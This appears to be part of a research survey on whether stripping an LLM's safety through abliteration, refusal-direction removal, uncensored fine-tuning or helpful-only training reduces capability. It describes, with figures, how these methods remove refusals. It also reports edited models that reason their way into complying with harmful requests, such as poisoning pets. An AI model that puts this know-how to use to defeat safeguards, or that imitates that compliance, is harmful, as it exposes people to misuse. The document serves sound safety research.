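Running five full tests on every candidate edit takes too long, so people who abliterate models often use a quicker check for damage. They give the original and edited models harmless prompts and compare the probabilities each assigns to every possible first fragment of its answer. A standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

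In Young's 2026 study, first-fragment divergence did not predict which models would lose ability. Across 56 edited models, its rank correlation with the change in capability was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a value near zero means almost no relationship. The two worst losses, in Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 2 32B under the corrected variant, occurred in edits that stayed within the permitted divergence.

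The 2025 comparison suggests the same, although it covers only three models. Young found that the optimised edit changed DeepSeek 7B's first fragment the least of any model tested, with a divergence of 0.043, yet DeepSeek lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. Mistral 7B lost 0.2 points, although its divergence was about seven times as large, at 0.317.

A measure that covers the whole answer did better. Young took the answers that each original model had given to 350 harmless prompts and asked how probable the edited model would have found them, fragment by fragment:

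divergence = the average of (log of original probability − log of edited probability), over every fragment of the answer.

A divergence of 0.1 means that the edited model gave each fragment roughly 90% of the probability that the original gave it. Among the 42 edited models, divergence ranged from 0.004 to 0.279, which corresponds to about 76%. The rank correlation between divergence and capability change was −0.48, so models that diverged more over whole answers tended to lose more capability.

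The difference makes sense because the first fragment of a harmless answer is often something like "The" or "Here", and an edit can leave that choice alone while disrupting the middle of a calculation or the fortieth line of a program. But even the better measure can't replace testing, since an edited model can phrase its answers differently without becoming less able. The published models with the fewest refusals had diverged further from their originals than Young's best edits had (0.085 to 0.151, against 0.042 to 0.060), and still scored within a point of them.

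### Reasoning models

Young switched reasoning off for every model in the 2026 study, including two Qwen models whose standard format starts with a reasoning section. This makes the comparison fair, but people use many current models with reasoning on, which the study didn't test. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and a refusal can form at any point in that text.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had learned by reinforcement learning, with explicit training to think through safety policies in its chain of thought. For each request, each model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers for each chain. The researchers scored every answer for compliance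 from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT scale.

Answers to the same request agreed much more when they followed the same chain of thought. In gpt-oss-20b, the typical spread of scores fell from 0.045 to 0.003 once the chain was fixed. So whether the models refused was not settled before they started to reason. On some requests, slightly rewording the first sentence of a chain switched one of the imitating models from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome usually took shape more gradually.

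The researchers then removed the refusal direction. They extracted it in two ways, from the activations at the end of the user's request and from the activations during the chain of thought. The two directions had little in common, which suggests that more than one contributes to refusal in these models. Both edits removed most refusals on 487 harmful or borderline requests:

| Model | Refused before editing | Refused after removing the end-of-request direction | Refused after removing the chain-of-thought direction |
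|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

They tested the capability of the chain-of-thought version on the 2025 AIME competition, the hardest subset of GPQA, and a short form of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which contains difficult reasoning puzzles. The edited model did worse in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically losing 5–30% of its original score. A model that had scored 60% would therefore fall to between 57% and 42%. The larger losses are far greater than any in the published edits that Young tested.

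In the same experiments, one edit, which used the end-of-request direction, made gpt-oss-20b fail to finish its chain of thought in 39.9% of attempts, up from 2.4%, because it got stuck in loops or wrote gibberish. The researchers measured this on a set of 24 harmful requests. The version they used for the capability tests left only 4.1% of chains unfinished on those requests, so the 39.9% figure doesn't explain the lower scores on AIME and GPQA. It does show that an edit can break a model's reasoning outright. When gpt-oss-20b did finish, its answers to the harmful requests scored highly for compliance throughout.

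### A crude edit or a real connection

Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability. This claim is narrower than entanglement in the full sense because it concerns only one direction.

The losses are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The hardest GPQA subset has 198 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a drop to 57% could easily be chance. A full year's two AIME papers contain only 30 problems, which gives a standard error of about 9 points at the same score. The overall pattern is stronger evidence of a loss. If the edits had made no difference and each test were an independent coin toss, scores would fall on ten or more of the 12 tests about 2% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because the tests aren't really independent, since one bad edit can lower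 all three of a model's scores.

The edits seem to have been crude. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose where in each network to take the direction from based on how well the edit produced harmful answers and whether the model still wrote complete, coherent text. They did not try to protect mathematics or science. Young's searches also penalised changes to harmless answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a 2024 method that is the simplest kind of abliteration, and the Gemma 4 results show how much methods can differ on a single model.

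Even models with little safety training lost ability, which looks more like general damage than like the removal of something that reasoning needed. If values were bound up with reasoning because developers had trained the two together, gpt-oss-20b should lose the most ability and models with little safety training the least. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of any safety training specific to the two DeepSeek models, which had copied their reasoning from a larger model. But ten of the 12 results fell, and every model took three tests, so each model must have got worse on at least one.

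Small amounts of damage could also add up over long chains of thought. If an edit added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake to each step of a solution, the model would lose about 3% of the answers it used to get right on three-step school problems and about 26% on 30-step competition problems. Those figures are invented, but they fall in the same range as the measured losses, and this explanation doesn't require a special link between refusal and reasoning. Any edit of similar size might do the same, which could be tested by removing a random direction from the same model and measuring how far its scores fall.

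Refusals and capability may still be connected. The edits to the reasoning models removed a larger share of refusals than most of Young's did, and removing the last few refusals may do the most damage to capability. A reasoning model also has to detect problems with its own plan, such as an algebra mistake or a request it should refuse, and it might use some of the same mechanisms for both. If so, even a careful edit would reduce capability. The Gemma 4 result and the published edits weaken this argument, since nearly all refusals were removed with small losses, but all of those models were tested without reasoning.

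The evidence is currently much better for chat models than for reasoning models, and it points to a small loss of capability. To test whether refusal and reasoning are connected, researchers could apply the best available edit to a reasoning model, confirm that nearly all its refusals are gone, and test it on hard problems with reasoning switched on and then off. A loss that appeared only with reasoning on, and that remained with a better edit and after a little ordinary retraining, would be evidence of a connection.

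### Changes that capability tests miss

Abliteration can also change a model without affecting its scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding. One benefit is that the model may refuse fewer harmless prompts. All the original models in Young's 2026 study refused some harmless prompts, often because they resembled harmful ones, and 41 of the 42 edited models did so significantly less often. The exception was the Gemma 4 model whose edit had failed. People who abliterate models for legitimate reasons, such as security testing or writing fiction, often want this reduction in refusals.

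Other changes affect a model's judgement. Young cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had produced no refusals even before the edit, so the edit must have altered more than the willingness to answer. A test with one right answer per question would not detect this. Such a model might be more optimistic than the original about lending money to a struggling business, even if their exam results were identical.

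The few published examples from the reasoning models hint at a related shift. In one, gpt-oss-20b received a request for ways to poison neighbourhood pets. The original model identified the request as disallowed in its chain of thought and refused. The edited model considered whether the user might want material for a story, assumed so and answered. Given a request about a drug laboratory, the edited model considered whether the user might be a scientist. Besides removing the final refusal, the edit made the model more inclined to find an innocent explanation, which could look much like optimism in other settings.

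Abliteration also leaves much of the original behaviour in place. Earlier research that Young cites found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so an edited model may still register that a request is dangerous. Its answers often keep the warnings and disclaimers. A social bias that varied with the prompt's writing system survived abliteration in another study he cites.

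## Whether safety and ability share the same parts of the network

The best edits have removed nearly all of a chat model's refusals while lowering its scores by about a point. If that is because refusal and ability use different parts of the network, researchers should be able to tell those parts apart. Some have found small sets of weights that matter for safety and little else. Others have found neurons and directions that safety shares with mathematics, learning in general or judgements of quality, and they often describe safety and ability as "entangled". They mean that the two overlap inside the model, which doesn't imply that removing one must harm the other.

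### Weights that matter for safety alone

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to locate safety in a model's weights. The researchers studied two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They estimated two scores for each weight, one for how much it mattered when the model refused harmful requests and one for how much it mattered when the model followed ordinary instructions.

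Removing the weights with the highest safety scores from the smaller model eliminated its refusals, but its average accuracy on six tests of everyday reasoning fell from 58% to about 35%. That is no better than guessing, which would score roughly 38% because three of the tests offer two options and three offer about four.

Wei and colleagues then removed only the weights that scored high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights this way made the model comply with nearly all the harmful requests, while accuracy stayed above 50%. They describe the effect on usefulness as mild, but a fall from 58% to 50% would erase about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

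A similar edit to ranks did better. A table of weights is a sum of simpler tables called ranks. The largest tables in this model have 4,096 ranks. Wei and colleagues removed ranks that mattered for refusal and lay at right angles to those that mattered for ordinary instructions. One such edit, which changed less than 2.5% of the ranks, left accuracy at 58%. The edited model complied with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests, and with more than 90% when the researchers also used either of two jailbreaks. Without the right-angle requirement, removing only the most important safety rank cut accuracy to 38%.

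A model's safety can also fail when its safety-critical weights stay unchanged. Wei and colleagues froze these weights and fine-tuned the model on harmless examples, a kind of training that often weakens refusals by accident. With 67% of its weights frozen, the model still complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

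### The judgement behind a refusal

Wei and colleagues point out that to refuse to help with a fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is harmful and write a suitable refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether recognising harm and refusing are distinct inside the model. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the formatting markers that come between the request and the answer.

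Cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one help separate how it detects harm from how it refuses. When a model accepted a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmful requests. By the end of the closing markers that follow the request, it resembled its state for other accepted requests. This suggests that the model detects harm before it determines whether to refuse. Leaving out the closing markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 96% to 58.9%.

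Resemblance alone can't show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Normally the model answers no. Pushing its activations in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, but pushing them in the refusal direction did not, which suggests that the two directions represent different things.

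They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of harm. A detector based on that judgement did as well as, or better than, a separate model trained to filter dangerous requests. Abliteration probably also leaves much of a model's sense of right and wrong in place, so the small losses in ability that follow it may understate what the model would lose if that sense were removed too.

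### A separate mechanism for harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, worked in the opposite direction. They tried to remove a model's ability to write harmful answers while leaving everything else alone. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and scored each weight by its contribution to those answers:

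score = weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

The loss measures how improbable the model finds the harmful answer. If a weight is 2 and the slope is −0.3, the score is −0.6, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues selected the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This changed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model.

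The edited models gave harmful answers much less often under every jailbreak tested, and the harmful answers they did give were less useful. When refusal was also disabled, they often replied to harmful requests with incoherent text. Scores on knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning changed little. Instruction-following fell the most, partly because the edited models refused more often, including on harmless questions about financial advice.

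Removing the weights that the researchers had identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, while a set for one harm shared almost no weights with a set for answering trivia questions. Two checks make it less likely that the method would find a separable mechanism for whatever it was applied to. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, and when Orgad and colleagues used the method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

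The edited models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain why they were dangerous. Removing the weights behind refusal instead damaged refusal and left the ability to write harmful text intact. Training the edited models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, so the edit seems to have left the knowledge in place but blocked its use.

Removing a model's harmful output while leaving its values alone is nearly the reverse of stripping them, but it still bears on whether safety and ability are entangled. Orgad and colleagues studied a series of saved versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, and found that harmful writing became easier to separate from other abilities as post-training went on, especially after training that taught the model to prefer safe answers. One might have expected safety training to mix safety with general skill instead. The researchers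 acknowledge that the effects of safety training are hard to tell apart from those of extra training in general.

### Directions that safety shares with learning

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim that safety has no separate part of the network. The researchers tested a popular idea for protecting models during fine-tuning. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version gives the changes made by safety training. If the subspace formed by the main directions of those changes affected only safety, a developer could filter harmful changes out of any later fine-tuning and keep the useful ones.

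Researchers fine-tuned five small Llama and Qwen models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. In one Qwen model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 47% to 60%, and the harmfulness of its answers rose from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Filtering out the supposed safety directions reduced both increases, but it reduced the gain in mathematics faster than filtering out random directions did, with no extra benefit for safety. Any change in these directions seemed to have a large effect, whether the new training was useful or harmful.

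Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model". But their filters act on new training. The filters removed some of the mathematics the model had just learned, while MMLU scores in the two models they checked stayed within about a point of each other across the filters. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of filter will not preserve safety without losing some of the newly learned ability, but it is much weaker evidence about how much ability a finished model loses when its safety is removed.

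The result from Ponkshe and colleagues also need not conflict with the studies that found separate weights, because a small, scattered set of weights can do a particular job without forming one of the main directions of change. The researchers say their results are compatible with the refusal direction. An edit can control refusal in one fixed model even if no stable safety subspace survives further training.

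### Neurons that refusal and mathematics both use

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) present more direct evidence of a loss of capability in *When Thinking Backfires*. They looked for the neurons, the simple units inside a network, that were most active when a model refused a harmful request. They did this by comparing each request with a reworded version that the model was sure to reject. They then silenced those neurons and measured how this affected the model's safety and mathematical ability.

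| Neurons silenced | Change in harmful answers | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | +13.26% | −18.19% |
| The same number, chosen at random | −2.19% | −7.32% |

Silencing random neurons serves as a control, because any damage to the network might hurt mathematics. Yamaguchi and colleagues had no such control when they abliterated reasoning models and saw most scores fall. Here, silencing the safety-critical neurons lowered mathematics scores by about 11 points more than silencing random ones, so safety and mathematics probably share neurons. Silencing the safety-critical neurons was also a poor way to strip a model's values, since the model lost more in mathematics than it gained in compliance. Yan and colleagues did not try to spare neurons that mattered for mathematics, and in this respect their edit resembles the one that wrecked Llama 2.

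The researchers also trained eight models to reason better by fine-tuning them on school mathematics problems. This raised the models' compliance with harmful requests by about 5 points on average, while training on similar text that required only copying had almost no effect. Some styles of reasoning made this worse. When the researchers rewrote the worked solutions to look for quick confirmation, rely on familiar shortcuts or follow only part of the instructions, compliance rose by 12.85 points on average among the four models of conventional design. It fell by 2.94 points when the solutions avoided those habits.

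To measure how far safety and mathematics compete, Yan and colleagues combined two changes in the neurons' activations. Let s be how much activations shrink on safety tasks during fine-tuning, and m how much they grow on mathematics. Their measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

RAS = 2sm / (s + m).

If s and m are both 0.4, RAS is 0.4, but if s is 0 and m is 0.8, RAS is 0. A high value requires both changes at once. RAS was higher after training on the lazier styles of reasoning. Within the safety-critical neurons, its correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65 across four models, although it was only 0.30 for one of them. For random neurons, the average was 0.06.

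The fine-tuning results show a trade-off in which mathematics improves as safety declines. If values supported ability, the two should decline together, as they did when Yan and colleagues silenced the shared neurons. The fine-tuning results are consistent with neurons that serve both purposes, but not with the idea that good values make a model better at mathematics. They could even mean that a model with weaker safety has more room to learn.

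### Good deeds and good grammar

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) uses the word differently. It examines whether models confuse different kinds of good. A kind act, a correct sentence and an expensive watch are all good in some sense, but a person would not call a sentence ungrammatical because it describes something cruel.

Cho and colleagues wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. This gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. A second set of 68 sentences added an irrelevant object with a known price, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

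In many open-weight models, morality affects other judgements. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.46. It rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 out of 10, and that of one about using retirement savings to fund clean water 9.29. Its price estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings, but only 0.2 to 0.3 with real prices. Bad grammar did not lower moral ratings. In the largest closed models, morality did not affect grammar ratings, although some smaller closed models mixed morality with price.

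The researchers then found a direction in the activations for each kind of value and altered the moral one while the model made its ratings. Its moral judgements got worse, as expected, but its judgements of grammar and price became more accurate. The correlation between estimated and real prices in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose each sentence has two activations, the first for morality, and the model calculates a grammar score as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Two equally grammatical sentences might have activations of (3, 4) if the deed described is kind and (−3, 4) if it is cruel. Their grammar scores are then 5.0 and 1.4. Setting the first activation to zero gives both sentences a score of 3.2, so morality no longer affects the grammar score.

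Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component because removing it did not work reliably. In the example, reversing it would make the cruel sentence score higher. Real models improved, which may mean that reversing the component at one layer only partly changes what later layers receive. The effect varied between layers, and 0.55 is the best result, so it probably overstates what a typical edit would achieve.

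### Could one sense of "good" connect values and skill?

These results raise the possibility that weakening a model's moral values would also make it less inclined to write correct code or check a calculation, if one sense of "good" covers both decent behaviour and good work. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from pre-training, because people use the word "good" for so many things. They found it in base models as well as finished ones. Post-training could in principle strengthen the overlap by rewarding kind answers and competent answers in the same way.

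Their own edit comes closest to testing the conjecture, and the result goes against it. Altering the moral direction made the models better at judging grammar and price, though a model that judges work better may not do it better. In the simplified example, removing the moral component made the comparison between two sentences fairer, but it also lowered the kind sentence's score from 5.0 to 3.2. A model that used such scores to choose between its own drafts might choose better, but one that used them to decide when a draft was good enough might behave differently in ways that are hard to predict.

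A proper test would weaken the moral direction, grade the essays, programs and proofs the model then writes, and compare the results with those from weakening a random direction of similar size. Cho and colleagues did not do this. They suggest that the closeness of different values might explain why emergent misalignment spreads from one kind of bad behaviour to others, and leave that to future work. Their evidence makes a shared sense of good plausible in some models, but gives no reason yet to expect that removing values would make a model's work worse.

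### Why location does not settle the cost

Removing safety can leave capability intact even when the two share parts of the network, as the earlier example of a model with two weights showed. Wei and colleagues found a way to remove most of Llama 2's refusals with no measurable loss on their six tests. Someone who wants to stop refusals needs to break only one of the steps that lead to them, and can choose one that the model uses for nothing else. Capability would have to suffer only if every step relied on something that ability also needs.

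The small size of a safety mechanism does not prove that removing it leaves a model's ability intact. Removing one rank out of 4,096 was enough to reduce Llama 2 to guessing, and Orgad and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing individual weights crippled a model. The measured size also depends partly on the method. Both teams excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks before counting the rest, so figures such as 3% and 0.001% cover only the part of the mechanism that those tasks don't use. The whole mechanism is larger, and Orgad and colleagues note that the model collapses if it keeps only the weights they identified.

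The same filtering limits what these experiments can show about character. Wei and colleagues identified safety-related weights by looking at refusals. A weight that made the model honest or careful in everyday conversation would have scored as important for ordinary instructions, so their selective edit would have left it alone.

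## Uncensored and helpful-only versions of models

Uncensored fine-tuning removes a model's refusals and also trains it on new examples, so the model's scores are harder to interpret than an abliterated model's. But studies of retraining cover much larger models than abliteration studies do, including one whose own developer removed its refusals.

### Llama 2 for under $200

When Meta released Llama 2 70B in 2023, no open-weight model was more capable, and Meta had put considerable work into its safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid that training on a single graphics chip for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the retrained one refused five. The retrained model also answered most of a separate set of questions about copyright, which the training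 examples hadn't covered.

The researchers measured no loss of capability. The model's score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag. Both tests are multiple choice, however, so a retrained model could recognise the right option as well as before and still write worse answers of its own.

### The same test on models of five sizes

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found this problem when they stripped Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They retrained each model on a small set of examples and also made abliterated versions of all but the largest.

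Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it at any size. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

Effective dangerous capability, the measure of usefulness to a misuser described earlier, is accuracy multiplied by compliance. It stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but grew with size among the stripped models, so the gap between the two versions widened. Greater knowledge alone would be enough to widen it. If two stripped models each complied with 95% of requests, one that got 55% of the questions right would score 0.52 and one that got 85% right would score 0.81. A developer who tested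 only the original models would see almost no difference between small and large ones.

The retrained models did write worse. On 100 harmless trivia questions, another model rated their answers 10 to 30 points lower than the original models' answers. The abliterated versions wrote about as well as before. Both methods removed refusals, so the damage probably came from the retraining rather than from the loss of refusals. Retraining on purely harmless examples also lowered the ratings.

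The drop in quality was smaller in larger models. If values became more closely tied to ability as models grew, we would expect the drop to be larger. The trend fits a simpler explanation, that a short round of training disturbs a large model less than a small one. The ratings are a rough guide, since *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as independent of whether an answer is true. Some of the drop may reflect a change in style.

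### The "evil twin"

Another FAR.AI team made a stronger claim in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), warning that a bad actor could turn a model into an equally capable "evil twin" with no ethical or legal limits. They retrained a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last three are closed models, but their developers let customers fine-tune them online, so stripping a model's values doesn't always require a copy of its weights.

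Before retraining, the four models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale. Afterwards, all of them scored above 80%. That is strong evidence that the refusals were gone, but a convincing answer can score well and still be wrong. Murphy and colleagues did not report mathematics, science or coding scores from before and after retraining, so the claim that the models were "equally capable" is based mainly on the team's reading of the outputs.

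One of the researchers' own results shows that a model can score higher on an automated harmfulness test while getting worse. A version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, which made it look better than the version they chose to report. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality had dropped considerably. The answers they read from the reported version were usually detailed, and some included reasoning. An uncensored model may still be as capable as the original, but that claim needs support from studies that measured ability directly.

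### OpenAI strips its own model

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI ran such a study before it released gpt-oss-120b the next month. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled person could make the model. They assumed that this person could spend millions of dollars on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch.

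They first made a helpful-only version by continuing reinforcement learning on a near-final copy of the model and rewarding it for complying. After small adjustments to the training, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA. The main text doesn't give the scores from before and after, so a loss of a point or two is possible.

OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to reason about its safety policies, so they are the most likely of the models discussed so far to have safety and reasoning tied together. Wallace and colleagues still removed nearly all refusals from the larger model and kept its ability on graduate-level science. In contrast, abliteration tended to lower reasoning scores in the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, including the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Size might explain part of the difference, but so might the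 method, since reinforcement learning can change a model in whatever way makes it comply, while abliteration makes a fixed change to its activations.

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b further, in separate runs, to make it as good as possible at biology and at hacking. The biology run started from the near-final copy, not the helpful-only version, and included training to comply. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained one scored above the experts' 20%. Part of that improvement came from losing the refusals, and part came from extra training and better use of a web browser. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking run improved the model's hacking by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused the hacking tests,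 so removing refusals could not improve its score.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk in biology, chemistry or hacking. On nearly all the tests, it did no better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level. The researchers had removed the model's refusals, so the danger was limited by its ability, and that limit will rise as open-weight models improve.

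### Removing political censorship

Chinese models often avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. This differs from refusing harmful requests, but developers train both behaviors in similar ways. Companies elsewhere have a commercial reason to remove the avoidance without damaging the model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so with the full 671-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and named the result R1 1776.

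Perplexity's article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the original model censored about 85% of its answers to sensitive questions, while judges rated none of R1 1776's answers as censored. The two models scored within a few tenths of a point of each other on MMLU, a reading test and a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a difference of less than half a problem. Perplexity's download page, *R1 1776*, says that the change had no effect on the model's core reasoning.

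In *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user sszymczyk compared R1 1776 with the original DeepSeek R1 on a test about family relationships. With 8 or 16 people to keep track of, both models scored 96% to 98%. With 32 people, R1 1776 scored 67.5% and the original scored 94.5%. With 64 people, R1 1776 scored 20.5% and the original scored 78%.

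Someone from Perplexity replied that the user had probably run the test incorrectly. DeepSeek's own service does not count a model's reasoning towards the limit on answer length, so the same limit could have cut off R1 1776's answers but not the original's. That would produce this pattern, because only the larger puzzles need very long reasoning. Small errors that accumulate over a long chain of thought would produce it too. Checking whether the failed answers had reached a conclusion would help distinguish the two explanations. A single user's disputed test is weak evidence of a loss, but the four public benchmarks would probably have missed a loss of this kind.

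*White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, by a newcomer to AI safety, describes an attempt to remove political bias and refusals from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026. The method was steering, without retraining. In English, steering reduced the share of biased answers from about half to 7%. It worked much less well on refusals, and on political bias when the questions were in Chinese.

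The writer guesses that the English bias was easier to remove because the developers had added it artificially, while refusals come from many sources, including general training to be nice. Chinese text may also carry the bias into the model during pre-training. If the guess is right, values that come from many parts of training are harder to remove than a narrow habit added at the end. But the writer didn't measure the model's other abilities, so the experiment can't show whether removing the more persistent values does more damage to them.

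### The versions that nobody publishes

Most of these examples are models that still worked after their values were stripped, because anyone who finds that a stripped model now writes nonsense is likely to delete it and try again. Murphy and colleagues were unusual in describing a version that had lost its ability to reason, and Wallace and colleagues had to make some adjustments before their model kept its scores. The people who make uncensored models also benefit from good scores, and the figures for Perplexity's model come from Perplexity itself.

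Published models can understate how much capability models usually lose when stripped of their values. Suppose ten people strip the same model. Nine of the resulting models lose 15 points and one loses 1, and only the last is published. The published result would suggest a loss of about 1 point, although the average was 13.6. It would still show the smallest loss, which is what matters both to someone who wants to misuse the model and to the question of whether capabilities are entangled with values.

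The filter still causes two problems. A developer who drops every version that scores badly on MMLU and AIME will end up with one that scores well on those tests, even if its other skills have got worse. And if some models are much harder to strip without damage than others, they may have no good uncensored version to download, so a survey of published ones would miss them. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided the second problem by retraining a whole family of models and reporting results for every size.

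### Does adding safety lower ability?

The studies above remove something from a finished model, while others start with a model before its safety training and test whether the training makes it worse. Researchers call any resulting loss a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which training on human ratings made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. It calls the tax inevitable and says that attempts to reduce it have left a slight loss.

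The best-known measurements come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They began with reasoning models that their developers had made from an ordinary chat model with 32 billion weights. Then they fine-tuned these models on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. In the first set, each example contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the second, longer chains of reasoning led to safe answers. One of the models scored as follows:

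| Version | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding reasoned safe answers | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much less safe. Safety training on short refusals reversed both changes and left accuracy below that of the original chat model, as if the model had stopped reasoning carefully about any question. Training on the longer examples lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered many harmful questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers train reasoning first and safety afterwards.

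Their figures don't quite support that. Nearly half of the 7.1-point loss comes from three extra wrong answers on AIME. In another of the models, the longer examples lowered accuracy on GPQA from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose by a point. In a third, which had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the same examples lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspected the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, and a model may lose less accuracy when the training text resembles its own.

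### Rewriting the lessons

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this suspicion. They had the model they planned to train restate, in its own words, the reasoning and answers in three sets of safety examples written by other models or people. Then they trained one copy of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on the original examples and another on the restated ones. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and answered safely 38.3% of the time.

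| Type of safety example | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, restated | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Structured assessments of harm | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Reasoning from a safety policy | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The restated examples produced almost the same safe behaviour, but the short refusals now lowered the model's score by 9 points instead of 39. Most of the original loss must therefore have come from the style of the examples. Xie and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning got worse as they added more of the original examples and recovered as they replaced more of them with restated ones. Scores still fell by 9 to 16 points with all three sets, so style may not explain the whole loss. Fine-tuning a small model on 1,000 or so examples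 of any kind might lower its scores, and a fair estimate of how much safety training reduces capability would subtract that effect.

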